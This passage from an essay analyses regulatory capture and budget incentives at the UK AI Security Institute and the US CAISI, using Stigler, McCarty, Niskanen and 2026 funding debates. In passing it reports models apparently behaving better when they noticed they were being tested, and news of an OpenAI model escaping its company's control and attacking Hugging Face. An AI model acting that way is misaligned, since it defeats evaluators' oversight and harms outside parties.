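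Powers over release could also make capture worse. A body that can delay a competitor's model has the kind of power that industries sought from regulators in Stigler's theory, so developers would have more reason to lobby it than to lobby an adviser. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* opposes turning AISI into a regulator because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. A separate regulator would partly meet this objection, since AISI could keep testing and leave the law to the regulator. But if the regulator acted on AISI's results, developers might treat the testers as inspectors and stop volunteering information.

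### Knowledge

An institute with access to a model still has to understand it, and the people who understand it best work for the developer. The political scientist Nolan McCarty examined this problem in "Complexity, Capacity, and Capture", a chapter in the book on capture that Carpenter and Moss edited. In a highly complex industry, firms hold most of the useful knowledge. A public agency with few experts of its own has to ask the firms for information or hire people who have worked for them, and either way the industry's view gets extra weight. Policy can then lean toward the industry even if every official is honest and wants what the public wants.

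From outside, this looks just like capture. The difference is in what officials would have decided without the industry's help. The industry's influence did harm if they would have reached a better decision, but if they would have decided in ignorance, the public may be better off with advice that leans a little toward the firms than with none. McCarty's argument also implies that the remedy is different, namely more in-house expertise. Ethics rules don't help much when nobody in the office can check what the company says.

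An institute's reliance on developers affects its evidence. A developer that explains how its filters work helps testers find weak spots, but it can also steer them toward the ones it already plans to fix. It also chooses which version of the model they receive. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in 2024 of a "bait-and-switch", in which the tested version differs from the one released to the public. It noted that even small changes can alter a model's behavior unpredictably. An accurate, unbiased report on the wrong version would still mislead readers, and the developer may have intended that.

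The Mythos 5 case is a rare example of how an institute handles this dependence. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they had noticed they were in a test. Anthropic knows how it trained the models, but by The Star's account, AISI's researchers do not receive such information from developers. An institute swayed by a developer's expertise would probably accept the developer's explanation. AISI did not, although without the training details it would have trouble proving the company wrong.

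Two studies have looked for industry influence across AI policy more widely. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and a charitable foundation, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

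| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Developers can be effective at influencing a testing body by shaping what its officials know. One way is agenda-setting, which means influencing which questions officials consider. A developer would do this by suggesting which dangers to test. Another is information management, which means controlling what officials learn about those questions, and here a developer would choose which internal results to share.

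The counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much influence it had. The sample was small and chosen partly for convenience, and the table of channels may have reminded experts of some they would not have raised themselves. The interviews covered US AI policy as a whole and took place before CAISI had much of a record. Most experts did not think that policy was captured. Those who worried about capture mainly feared weak rules or no rules at all, which is closer to corrosive capture than to Stigler's cases. Wei and colleagues agree with McCarty that some industry involvement is desirable because it brings expertise.

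*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, drawn from earlier research and media reports. The researchers tested the list on 25 articles, then used another 75, all from Reuters, to see which mechanisms came up most often. They marked 249 instances across the 100 articles. The most frequent categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, and evasion or contentious readings of existing law. The most frequent justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that it conflicts with the national interest.

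Birhane and colleagues call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but they also say their study doesn't measure how much of it occurs. The average of about two and a half instances per article partly reflects what Reuters considers news, which includes copyright lawsuits but not quiet conversations about which version of a model to test. Their list can help researchers decide where to look, but neither their count nor the interviews can show that a developer has changed an institute's findings.

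### Jobs

Many testers could earn more at the companies whose models they test, which gives developers something to offer them. Economists disagree about the effect of such job prospects. One hypothesis is that officials go easy on companies that might later hire them. The rival human-capital hypothesis is that officials are tough in order to demonstrate their skill, because companies want to hire the best people.

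De Chiara and Schwarz (2021), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, set out the case for leniency in a formal model. In each period a firm has a new product that would earn it a private benefit *G*. With probability *q* the product is unsafe and would cause damage *D* to other people. A policymaker decides whether to allow it and relies on an expert for information, and the numbers satisfy

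*D* > *G* > *qD*

The policymaker would forbid a product she knew was unsafe, because *D* is larger than *G*. Without information, she would allow it, because the benefit is larger than the expected damage. The expert receives evidence only if the product is unsafe. He can hide that evidence but cannot invent any, so a corrupt expert reports that he found nothing.

Suppose *G* is 40, *D* is 100 and *q* is 0.2. With an honest expert, the firm sells its product only in the 80% of cases where it is safe, so the average social gain is 32. If the expert always hides the evidence, the firm always sells, and the average gain is 40 − 20 = 20. Capture reduces the social gain by 12 per period and benefits the firm by 8, part of which it can spend on the expert's future salary.

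The firm cannot put such a promise in a contract, so the expert has to trust the firm. De Chiara and Schwarz argue that a job works better than a bribe here because everyone can see a firm hire a former official, whereas a bribe has to stay secret. Later experts notice that lenient predecessors did well, so no one needs to make an explicit offer. The firm can also truthfully say that it wanted the person's skills. If the firm deals with the agency only once or cares little about the future, the promise is not believable and capture fails. AI developers release new models every few months, so they seem to meet the condition of repeated dealings.

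The best evidence for leniency comes from the US patent office. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied more than 10,000 examiners and over a million applications from 2001 to 2015. The office approved 63% of the applications, and about 1,000 of the examiners left to practice patent law. Chicago Booth, the business school where Wollmann works, reports that these examiners were 10% more likely to grant patents and granted 10–16% more patents to the firms that later hired them.

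A firm might hire an examiner simply because they had got on well, so Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for signs of motive. Examiners were also more generous to firms near their old universities, perhaps because they hoped to live there again. That evidence is ambiguous, because Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Ryan Israelsen found a similar preference for home states among credit analysts and attributed it to fond memories. De Chiara and Schwarz summarize two other results that are harder to explain without a motive. Examiners were less generous when outside events, such as a recession, made firms less likely to hire, and the patents in question later received substantially fewer citations, which suggests that the examiners had applied a lower standard.

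Evidence for the human-capital hypothesis comes from lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and two co-authors found that lawyers who later left for private law firms had pursued their cases more aggressively than their colleagues, for example by obtaining higher damages or seeking criminal proceedings. De Chiara and Schwarz describe the association as weak and note that lawyers who later took jobs in Washington tended to be laxer. DeHaan told Chicago Booth that ambitious lawyers might have picked the cases that were easiest to win, and there are no data on case selection to rule this out. A study of more than 35,000 American banking regulators similarly found that those who left for the private sector tended to be tougher before they left.

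The findings conflict less than they seem to. The SEC's lawyers joined law firms, which want good litigators and were not the targets of the SEC's cases, while the patent examiners joined firms whose applications they had judged. Elisabeth Kempf found both patterns among credit analysts. Those who left for investment banks were more accurate than their peers in general, but some evidence suggested they were less accurate about the companies they were about to join, though she had few such cases. Still, an official may work hard to impress employers in general and yet go easy on one firm.

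A tester at an institute who hopes to work for a developer has reason to test its models hard but to avoid embarrassing it in public. Developers employ their own teams to attack their models before release, and the best way to get a job on such a team is to find weaknesses that others missed. But a company that admires a tester's attack can still resent the press release about it. Job prospects should therefore distort an institute's tests less than its wording and its decisions about what to publish, and the tester's future employer should benefit most.

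To check this, a researcher would need to know who worked on each test and where they went next. Even then, the sample would be too small for a statistical study like the one of patent examiners, because AISI has just over 100 technical staff and deals with a handful of leading developers.

More is public about people moving the other way, from developers to the institute. The AI Security Institute has listed Jade Leung, who previously led OpenAI's governance team, as its chief technology officer. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Hiring such people is one answer to McCarty's problem, because they can check a developer's claims without asking the developer. Such hiring could also bring the industry's outlook into the institute.

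There is some evidence that hiring testers from developers does more harm than losing testers to them. In a study of Brazilian health purchasing that De Chiara and Schwarz cite, officials who later joined private suppliers had bought products at lower prices, while officials who came from a supplier bought more from their old employer and paid it higher prices. But some people leave AI companies because they object to how the companies behave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said publicly that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to Jones. If an institute hires people who left for such reasons, they may be harder on their old employers than an outsider would be. We therefore can't tell which way a tester leans just from the fact that they once worked for a developer.

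Governments could forbid testers to take jobs with developers, but that would make testers difficult to hire. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has attracted top technical staff although it pays less than the private sector. Some of these staff may accept the lower salary because they expect a better one later. De Chiara and Schwarz propose a narrower ban that applies only to experts who reported no evidence of danger. Developers could then no longer reward an expert with a job for hiding evidence, but an expert who reported a problem could still go to work for them.

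This works in the model because the expert cannot invent evidence. At an institute, it could create alarm bias. A tester who honestly found a model harmless would lose the chance of a job with its developer, but could keep that chance by describing a minor weakness as a serious one. De Chiara and Schwarz add that a firm that can affect how safe its product is might invest too little in safety, because an unsafe product gives the expert something to report and leaves the firm free to hire him. A waiting period of the same length for everyone would avoid both problems, though they doubt that one length would suit many different agencies.

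### Money

Developers also contribute to one of AISI's programs, the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers to study alignment, or how to make AI systems behave as people intend. When the British government announced the fund in July 2025, with about £15 million, the backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which offered cloud computing credits. In February 2026, OpenAI pledged about £5.6 million and Microsoft also joined. The government then said the fund totaled £27 million, which made OpenAI's share about a fifth.

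OpenAI's pledge to the grant fund gives it much less influence over a test report than its power to withhold a model. The fund supports researchers outside the AI Security Institute and does not pay for the institute's model tests. The institute lists its grant-making separately from the £66 million a year it receives in public funding. If OpenAI withdrew, some university projects would lose money, but the testers would keep their salaries and computers. OpenAI made a single pledge, equal to about 8% of one year's public funding.

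Developers' donations to the alignment research fund could also influence the institute less directly. An official who runs the fund may not want a colleague's harsh report to upset a donor just before the next round of grants. The fund also supports academics who might otherwise criticize developers or the institute. Birhane and colleagues review evidence from the tobacco, drug and oil industries that company money can shape what researchers study and conclude, and academic capture came up in 10 of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues. But the fund pools money from governments, charities and several competing companies, so no single donor can expect much in return. Developers also have an honest reason to pay for alignment research, since they need the results.

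A company can support an institute without giving it money, as OpenAI did when it called for more CAISI funding. If developers are to pay for testing, a compulsory levy would give them less influence than donations, because they could not threaten to stop paying. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested fees or levies in 2024, noting that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run. The drug and finance industries already pay for their regulators through such charges.

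## The budget-maximizing model and why it predicts emphasis on threats

Governments pay for most of an institute's work, so its leaders have to persuade a minister or legislature that the work is worth the money. This is easier when the danger looks large. *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, by the economist William Niskanen (1968), sets out the best-known model of how public bodies bargain for their budgets. Niskanen was writing about how much public bodies produce, not how they describe threats. His model predicts a bias toward alarm only if the minister or legislature learns about the danger from the institute itself.

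### Niskanen's model

For Niskanen, a bureau is a public body that supplies an output in return for a total budget, instead of charging for each unit. An AI institute's output would be its tests and advice. *Bureaucracy and public economics*, a review of his collected work, adds two features from his 1971 book. Nobody at a bureau may legally keep unspent money as personal income, and the sponsor that funds it is passive, meaning it accepts or rejects the bureau's proposal without looking carefully at alternatives.

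Niskanen assumed that officials try to maximize their bureau's total budget. They may want a higher salary, more power, a better reputation or an office that is easier to run, and he argued that a larger budget brings all of these. Even an official who cares mainly about the public interest needs money to change things.

The sponsor knows what each level of output is worth to it, but only the bureau knows what that output costs. The bureau can therefore offer a fixed amount of output for a fixed sum and present this as the only choice. The sponsor agrees if the output is worth at least that sum, because otherwise it gets nothing.

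Let *Q* be the bureau's output and *V* the value to the sponsor of one more unit. The model assumes that this value falls steadily:

*V* = *a* − *bQ*

Here *a* is the value of the very first unit, and *b* is the amount by which the value drops with each further one. Adding up the values of all the units gives *B*, the largest budget the sponsor would pay for an output of *Q*:

*B* = *aQ* − (*b*/2)*Q*²

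On the cost side, the average cost of a unit is *c* + *dQ*, where *c* is the cost at very low output and *d* is the rate at which the average rises. The least it can cost to produce *Q* units is then

*TC* = *cQ* + *dQ*²

The bureau picks the *Q* that makes *B* largest, as long as *B* covers *TC*. It expands until the budget just covers the cost, at *Q* = 2(*a* − *c*)/(*b* + 2*d*), or until an extra unit is worth nothing to the sponsor, at *Q* = *a*/*b*, whichever output is lower.

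Niskanen called a bureau "budget-constrained" if it expands until its budget only just covers its costs. It wastes nothing in producing its output, but it produces too much. A "demand-constrained" bureau stops expanding because extra output is worthless. It also produces too much, and its budget exceeds its costs, which he called "fat". Its officials have no reason to find out how cheaply they could work, or to tell anyone.

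### A worked example

In Niskanen's example, marginal value is 200 − *Q* and average cost is 75 + 0.25*Q*, so *a* is 200, *b* is 1, *c* is 75 and *d* is 0.25. A competitive industry would expand until the value of the last unit equaled its price, where 200 − *Q* = 75 + 0.25*Q*. It would sell 100 units at 100 each, for a total of 10,000. Buyers would value those units at 15,000, so they would gain 5,000.

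A bureau with the same costs produces 2 × 125 / 1.5, or 166.7 units, and receives 19,444. This equals both the cost of the output and its value to the sponsor, so the sponsor gains nothing. The bureau spends the 5,000 that buyers would have gained, and more, on extra units that cost more than they are worth. The last unit adds about 158 to the bureau's costs but only 33 to the sponsor's benefit.

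If a persuasive warning raises *a* from 200 to 220, the sponsor values every unit at 20 more than before. Output rises to 193.3, and the budget rises to 23,844, an increase of about 23% from a 10% increase in the value of the first unit.

Most of this increase would also occur in a competitive industry, whose revenue would rise by about 21% if buyers came to value its product that much more. But each firm would receive only part of the increase and so would have little reason to pay for persuading buyers, whereas a bureau that is the only supplier receives all of it.

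If the warning is true, the sponsor breaks even, as it did before. If it is false, the sponsor pays 23,844 for output worth 19,978 and loses 3,867.

### When a warning brings in money

Niskanen expected officials to spend a significant part of their time promoting their bureau, with help from its specialized suppliers. For an AI institute, these allies might be firms that build tests or researchers who hope for its grants.

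His remark about "need" concerns the slope of demand, *b*, not its starting value, *a*. He suggested that a bureau might gain from "promotional activities citing public 'need' or military 'requirement'" that the sponsor must meet at any cost. Demand becomes steeper when people believe they can't do without something, because they value the first units very highly and later ones much less. Suppose *b* rises to 2 and *a* to 300. A competitive industry would still sell 100 units for 10,000, but the bureau's budget would rise from 19,444 to 22,500. The bureau would produce only 150 units, at a cost of 16,875, leaving 5,625 to spare. An institute that says the country must be able to test every major model, whatever the price, makes this kind of argument.

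In the basic model, the sponsor already knows what the bureau's output is worth to it, but only the bureau knows its costs, so it has reason to lie about them. An institute that behaved as the model describes would tell the minister that no useful testing is possible with a smaller team. It would have no reason to exaggerate the danger, because nothing it wrote would change the minister's opinion of the danger.

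Alarm bias therefore needs one more assumption. With *R* again standing for the level of risk that the institute's reports convey, let

*a* = *a*₀ + *kR*

where *a*₀ is what the first unit would be worth if the reports showed no risk, and *k* measures how much the sponsor's valuation depends on them. With invented values of 100 for *a*₀ and 10 for *k*, an institute whose evidence supports a risk of 10 can have an *a* of 200 by reporting honestly. If it makes the risk look like 12, *a* becomes 220 and its budget grows by 23%. If *k* is zero, the exaggeration earns nothing.

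The size of *k* depends on who else the sponsor can ask. Any university with enough computing power can test an open-weight model, so a minister who doubts the institute's account can get another. Only the developer and a few chosen testers can examine an unreleased model. An institute that exaggerated to raise money would therefore gain more from claims about unreleased models, and most from secret findings that it shared only with the officials who set its budget.

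A sponsor who knows about this incentive may discount whatever the institute reports. That protects the sponsor from paying too much, but it also penalizes honest institutes, because the sponsor will underestimate any risk they describe accurately. Their staff might then exaggerate so that the sponsor's discounted estimate is correct.

A warning can also backfire. The sponsor is paying for protection, and the value of that protection depends on the size of the threat and on whether the institute can reduce it. Suppose an institute reports that, after three years of its work, every leading model is more dangerous than ever. The minister may conclude that the testing has achieved little. If *a* falls from 200 to 180 as a result, the budget in Niskanen's example falls to 15,400, about a fifth less than before the warning. Even a minister who fully believes the warning may give the money to a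 regulator or security agency with the power to act on it.

An institute that wants to grow would therefore stress threats that more testing could reduce. It can make a better case for more staff by reporting that a new model has unfamiliar hacking abilities of unknown extent than by reporting that nothing can stop them. The bias would show in which dangers the institute chose to test and how it described the gaps in its knowledge, even if it reported each result accurately.

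### Do officials want the budget or what is left over?

In *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the economist David Friedman objects that officials have little reason to want a large budget for its own sake. He imagines an official, Abe, who has $10 million but must spend $9.9 million on paper for tax forms, which leaves $100,000 for his own pay, his secretary and his rent. Another official, Bernie, has $1 million and no duties. Most people would rather be Bernie, and Friedman concludes that officials care about the surplus, the difference between their budget and the lowest cost of the output they have promised.

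Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger made a similar criticism in 1974, and Niskanen named them among the critics who had most influenced him. He revised the model accordingly in *Bureaucrats and Politicians* (1975). The political scientist David Weimer, a former student of his, explains that Niskanen was already unhappy with the original model's result that a budget-constrained bureau produces too much but does so efficiently. This didn't match the waste he had seen in government.

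In the revised model, officials care about their income and their perquisites, the job's benefits other than pay. Both depend on the bureau's output and on its discretionary budget, the surplus *B* − *TC*. A private manager can usually take part of a surplus as pay. Civil service rules forbid this, so an official takes it in other forms, including an easier job with more staff than the work requires. Weimer adds that officials have a reason to hide the surplus, since a sponsor that discovered it would offer a smaller budget next time.

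This changes the predicted output but strengthens the incentive to warn. An official in Niskanen's example who cared only about the discretionary budget would produce 83.3 units at a cost of 7,986, persuade the sponsor to pay 13,194, and have 5,208 left over. If a warning then raised *a* to 220, the surplus would grow by 35%, to 7,008. So Friedman's objection doesn't count against alarm bias, even if it is right about what officials want. It suggests that an institute's leaders would rather have money they can direct than money tied to a long list of promised tests.

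### A sponsor that bargains back

The original model assumes a passive sponsor, which reveals the most it would pay for every level of output and then lets the bureau choose. Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, shows that the prediction of overproduction depends on this all-or-nothing offer. He draws on the economist Earl Thompson's objection that a sponsor can refuse to pay more per unit than the last unit is worth to it, even if it doesn't know the bureau's costs. In Niskanen's example, the last of 166.7 units is worth 33.3, so the sponsor would pay only 5,556 for all of them. That would not cover the bureau's costs, so the bureau would have to propose a smaller output. Its best offer would be 100 units for 10,000, the same as a competitive industry's.

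In *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, Miller and Moe (1983) add an active sponsor to the model. Their legislature works through a committee that pays a flat price per unit of output, and they compare two ways the committee can negotiate.

Under "demand-revealing" oversight, the committee first discloses how much it would buy at each price. The bureau then claims whatever cost per unit will bring it the largest budget. Under "demand-concealing" oversight, the bureau must first state how much it would supply at each price. Since it doesn't know what the committee will pay, it can't tell which lie would help. It does best by promising as much output as each price will cover, which reveals its true average cost. The committee then buys the amount it wants.

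With Niskanen's numbers, a committee that reveals its demand gets 100 units for 10,000, and one that conceals it gets 83.3 units for 7,986. Either committee gets something worth more than it paid, provided that it wants what the whole legislature wants. Miller and Moe conclude that legislatures are more to blame for excessive government than officials are. *The sponsor strikes back* (Lawrence 1990) also models ways for a sponsor to get a better deal from such a bureau.

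Niskanen's partial answer was that legislators tend to join committees whose subject they care about, so a bureau negotiates with its own supporters. Miller and Moe found that his results reappear in an extreme case, where the committee values the service far more than the legislature does and also reveals its demand. But they note that research on budgeting had found the committees in charge of spending to be frugal.

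When the sponsor bargains harder, the bureau's budget shrinks, but the bureau's reward for a successful warning hardly changes. The table applies the formulas to Niskanen's example before and after *a* rises by 10%.

| Arrangement | Budget before the warning | Budget after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing offer, official wants the largest budget | 19,444 | 23,844 | 23% |
| All-or-nothing offer, official wants the largest surplus | 13,194 | 16,594 | 26% |
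| Flat price, sponsor reveals its demand | 10,000 | 12,100 | 21% |
| Flat price, sponsor conceals its demand | 7,986 | 9,586 | 20% |

Tough negotiation stops a bureau from lying about costs, but it doesn't help a sponsor who has been misled about the danger, because that sponsor wants more protection and willingly pays for it. A sponsor also has difficulty concealing demand that the bureau helped to create. The head of an institute may not know exactly what the minister would pay for more testing, but does know what the minister has just read about the risks.

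The resulting budget might still be too small. Conybeare points out that a sponsor pays only for benefits to its own taxpayers, so bureaus whose work also helps outsiders tend to receive less than that work is worth. AISI gives its testing software to other countries' institutes, and a weakness it finds in an American model may be fixed for users everywhere. An exaggerated warning could then push British spending closer to the level best for the world. But the reports would still be biased, and they would mislead anyone who relied on them for another decision, such as whether to restrict a model.

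### Tests of the model

Economists have mostly tested whether bureaus produce too much. *Budget-maximizing governmental agencies* (McGuire, 1981) did this using the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price per unit falls by 1%. As a bureau expands, its sponsor's total spending rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one. A budget-maximizing bureau would never expand so far that its budget shrank, so researchers should find elasticities of at least one. In Niskanen's example, the elasticity at the bureau's chosen output is 1.4.

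McGuire compared this prediction with existing estimates for public services. According to Conybeare, three of the studies reported a total of 19 elasticities, and only six were greater than one. In most cases, then, bureaus seemed to be producing more than would have maximized their budgets. The model also implies limits on how the demand for public employees responds to wages, and McGuire found no support for those either.

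Most of these studies examined local governments. McGuire suggested that local sponsors know more and take a larger part in budget decisions than the sponsors of national agencies. That would make the result a poor guide to an AI institute, whose sponsor can't easily judge its work. Conybeare doubts this explanation because a well-informed sponsor would have no reason to push output beyond a level that was already too high. He thinks it more likely that the bureaus lacked the bargaining power Niskanen assumed they had.

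In 1975, Niskanen tested the model by comparing the budgets of merged American bureaus with what they might have received separately. He found that some mergers had led to larger budgets, and he took this as a sign that bigger bureaus have more power over their sponsors. But a government may well merge bureaus because it plans to do more in their field, in which case the budgets would have grown anyway.

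*The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat* (2002), by the political scientist Julie Dolan, uses surveys and interviews from 1996 and 1997 to compare the public's views on federal spending with those of the Senior Executive Service, the top career officials in the US government. Government Executive (2002) reports that the survey covered 15 programs, and that the officials were keener than the public to spend more on only two of them, the environment and foreign aid. Fewer than 10% of the officials wanted more spending on Social Security, compared with 47% of the public.

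The comparison with the public is limited as evidence. Dolan acknowledged that the officials may have known more about existing spending and political realities, and that Americans tend to call government wasteful while asking for more of most programs. Her results for officials' own departments are better evidence. Executives at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which their department handled, and they rated public schools as more deserving of an increase.

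These results are still compatible with the revised model. Much of the money for health care and Social Security goes straight to doctors, hospitals and pensioners, so an official who helps to distribute it is in Abe's position. Officials might be indifferent to such spending and still want more staff and freedom for their own offices. An AI institute spends much of its budget on its own specialists and computers, so its leaders have more to gain from an increase. The survey also recorded what officials said they preferred, and they may have been less frugal in their next budget requests.

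*The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collects two decades of work on the question. It covers how public employees vote, their political attitudes, how public-sector unions affect spending, and how officials fare under conservative governments. Weimer describes the overall record as mixed. He adds that the model is hard to test because its predictions depend on how the sponsor supervises the bureau, and harder still if officials may want things other than a large budget.

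In the same volume, *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (Kiewiet 1991) reviews the statistical studies. One of them, by Thomas Borcherding, related the growth of government to changes in income, wealth and population, and concluded that greater public demand could account for only about half of it. The other half isn't necessarily due to officials, because it would include the effects of anything the equation left out. Conybeare also notes that the budget-maximizing model doesn't explain growth. It predicts that a bureau will be too large, but the bureau would keep growing only if its officials kept gaining power.

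Niskanen (1996) later called the general approach of his book clearly incomplete. None of these tests examined whether public bodies exaggerate threats, but they do weaken the claim that officials routinely get the budgets they want, and so the assumption that exaggerating threats would increase their budgets. An institute could still overstate a danger in the hope of more money, even if it didn't get any.

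### Competition among testers

Niskanen's preferred remedy was competition. He wanted governments to encourage new bureaus and let existing ones take over one another's work, with rules against collusion like those that apply to private companies. A sponsor could then move money from a poor performer to a better one. Reformers usually prefer to merge bureaus with similar functions, which he thought made the bureaus less efficient.

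He also proposed paying a bureau's most senior staff more when they produced the same output on a smaller budget. At an AI institute, this could replace a bias toward emphasizing threats with a bias toward reassurance. The cheapest way to complete a test is to stop early, so rewarding savings would encourage less thorough testing unless the sponsor could measure the quality of the tests as well as their number.

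Miller and Moe agree that competition between public bureaus always helps, because it shows the sponsor what the work really costs. They are less sure about private suppliers. Competition gives the sponsor more bargaining power over them, and under some cost conditions the sponsor then buys less than would be best for society.

Rivalry between institutes could check inflated claims as well as inflated costs. If one institute reports that a model can plan a cyberattack unaided, another can repeat the test and embarrass the first by exposing any exaggeration. This works only if both have access to the same model, and access to unreleased models depends on developers and governments.

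Rival testers nevertheless share an interest in making the threat look large. If two of them split the budget in Niskanen's example equally, a warning that raises the total from 19,444 to 23,844 gives each an extra 2,200, half of what a single tester would gain, while the tester that issued the warning takes all the blame if it proves false. Each therefore has less reason to exaggerate than a single tester would, but also little reason to expose the other's exaggeration. If the second tester shows that the warning was wrong and the total drops back to 19,444, it would need more than 61% of the money to be better off than if it had kept quiet.

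Private auditors have less reason to keep quiet when an institute exaggerates threats, because their income doesn't depend on a government's fear of AI. They may soon be common. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. If these auditors examine models as well as company procedures, they will be able to contradict the institute.

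But developers will be hiring the auditors. In Niskanen's remedy, the sponsor chooses between competing suppliers and wants good work at a low price. A developer may instead prefer the auditor least likely to cause trouble, and auditors that want its business will know this. Competition would then push them all toward reassurance bias.

This can happen even if every auditor is honest. Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 5 on a ten-point scale, and three careful auditors, each with a small random error, arrive at 4, 5 and 6. Their average is correct, but if the developer commissions all three audits and publishes only the mildest, the public sees a 4. Over many models, audits published this way will understate the risk. A developer that can choose between several countries' institutes could do something similar by giving the best access to the one whose methods find the least risk.

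A government could prevent this by making developers publish every audit they commission, or by choosing the auditor itself and charging the developer for the work. If the government chose the auditors, they would have to please it rather than the companies they examine, and they would compete with the institutes for its money.

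## What staff of a small expert institute stand to gain

Niskanen assumed that a larger budget brings officials something they want. Whether this holds at an institute depends on who asks for the money and how much of it could benefit the people who test the models.

### The two budgets

The AI Security Institute (AISI) receives £66 million a year and says it has long-term resourcing commitments. A budget memorandum from its parent department, DSIT (2026), gives a slightly higher research budget of £69.0 million for 2025–26, after an increase of £3.0 million during the year. The Star reports total government backing of £360 million. Growth before 2025 is hard to trace because the department dates the institute from the start of the 2025–26 financial year and records no research spending for the year before, although AISI had existed since 2023. The £100 million that launched its predecessor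 was a starting sum, so it isn't comparable with the annual figures.

AISI accounts for about 0.5% of the department's research spending. A minister could double its budget without much effect on the total, so has little reason to examine its costs. In this respect the minister resembles the passive sponsor in Niskanen's model. But AISI's budget rose by only 4.5% in 2025–26, and the department doesn't give reasons for changes of 10% or less, so outsiders can't tell whether the institute asked for the increase.

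CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Any efforts by its staff to maximize its budget had therefore not increased it over that period.

### The House debate of June 2026

On June 25, 2026, the House Science, Space and Technology Committee considered a bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to make CAISI permanent by writing it into law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice the existing allocation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate bill.

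Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, because CAISI would have too many responsibilities for the smaller sum. He then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. He also proposed removing a cap on how many "critical technical experts" it could hire, but withdrew that too because the right number was unclear.

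Neither withdrawal reflected open opposition to more money. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, the committee's Republican chairman supported the increase and suggested that the right figure might be even higher, but he did not want the funding question to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million. The committee approved the bill 29 to 0.

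The House Science Committee record shows that members adopted amendments on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and tracking AI systems that do AI research by themselves. CAISI would therefore get three more tasks with no increase in the $20 million.

This is an odd version of Niskanen's bargain. The legislators wanted more output and admitted they didn't know what it would cost. In Niskanen's model, a budget-maximizing bureau exploits that ignorance by naming a high price and presenting it as the only choice, but here a legislator named the price and then withdrew it.

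Calls for more money continued in July. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the same committee that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", and Obernolte repeated that it probably needed close to $100 million a year. He cited news from that week that an OpenAI model had escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI, not CAISI, had disclosed the incident, so the warning that strengthened the case for CAISI's budget came from a developer.

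CAISI's allocation was still $10 million in November, according to ABC News. For fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee supports AI research at CAISI's parent agency and elsewhere, but it also tells agencies to keep reducing their operating expenses (*Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*).

The public requests for a bigger CAISI came from legislators in both parties, a White House official and OpenAI. Press accounts of the two House meetings quote nobody from CAISI. The lack of quotes from staff is weak evidence of restraint, because American officials normally send budget requests through their department and the White House, and British officials negotiate with their department and the Treasury. Staff may have asked for much more in private. But a budget campaign needs a leader, and CAISI lacked a permanent one for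 much of 2026.

### A developer that lobbies for its tester

In early June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI law, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, went to Washington to promote it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026), Altman planned to ask Congress for more money for the Commerce Department's testing program and to oppose any rule requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model. OpenAI also wanted the program to hire scientists with expertise in cybersecurity and biological weapons. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a request that the program be able to evaluate models but have no authority to block them.

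The blueprint's details, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) goes through provision by provision, matter more than the general request. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, once it had enough expertise. It could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would also have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Federal law would also override state laws on the same risks.

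Niskanen expected a bureau's specialized suppliers to help promote it, but the suppliers he had in mind earn money from the bureau's budget. OpenAI supplies models for CAISI to test, and it would not obviously earn more if CAISI grew. OpenAI looks more like a customer that values the service, or a company that prefers this kind of oversight to the alternatives.

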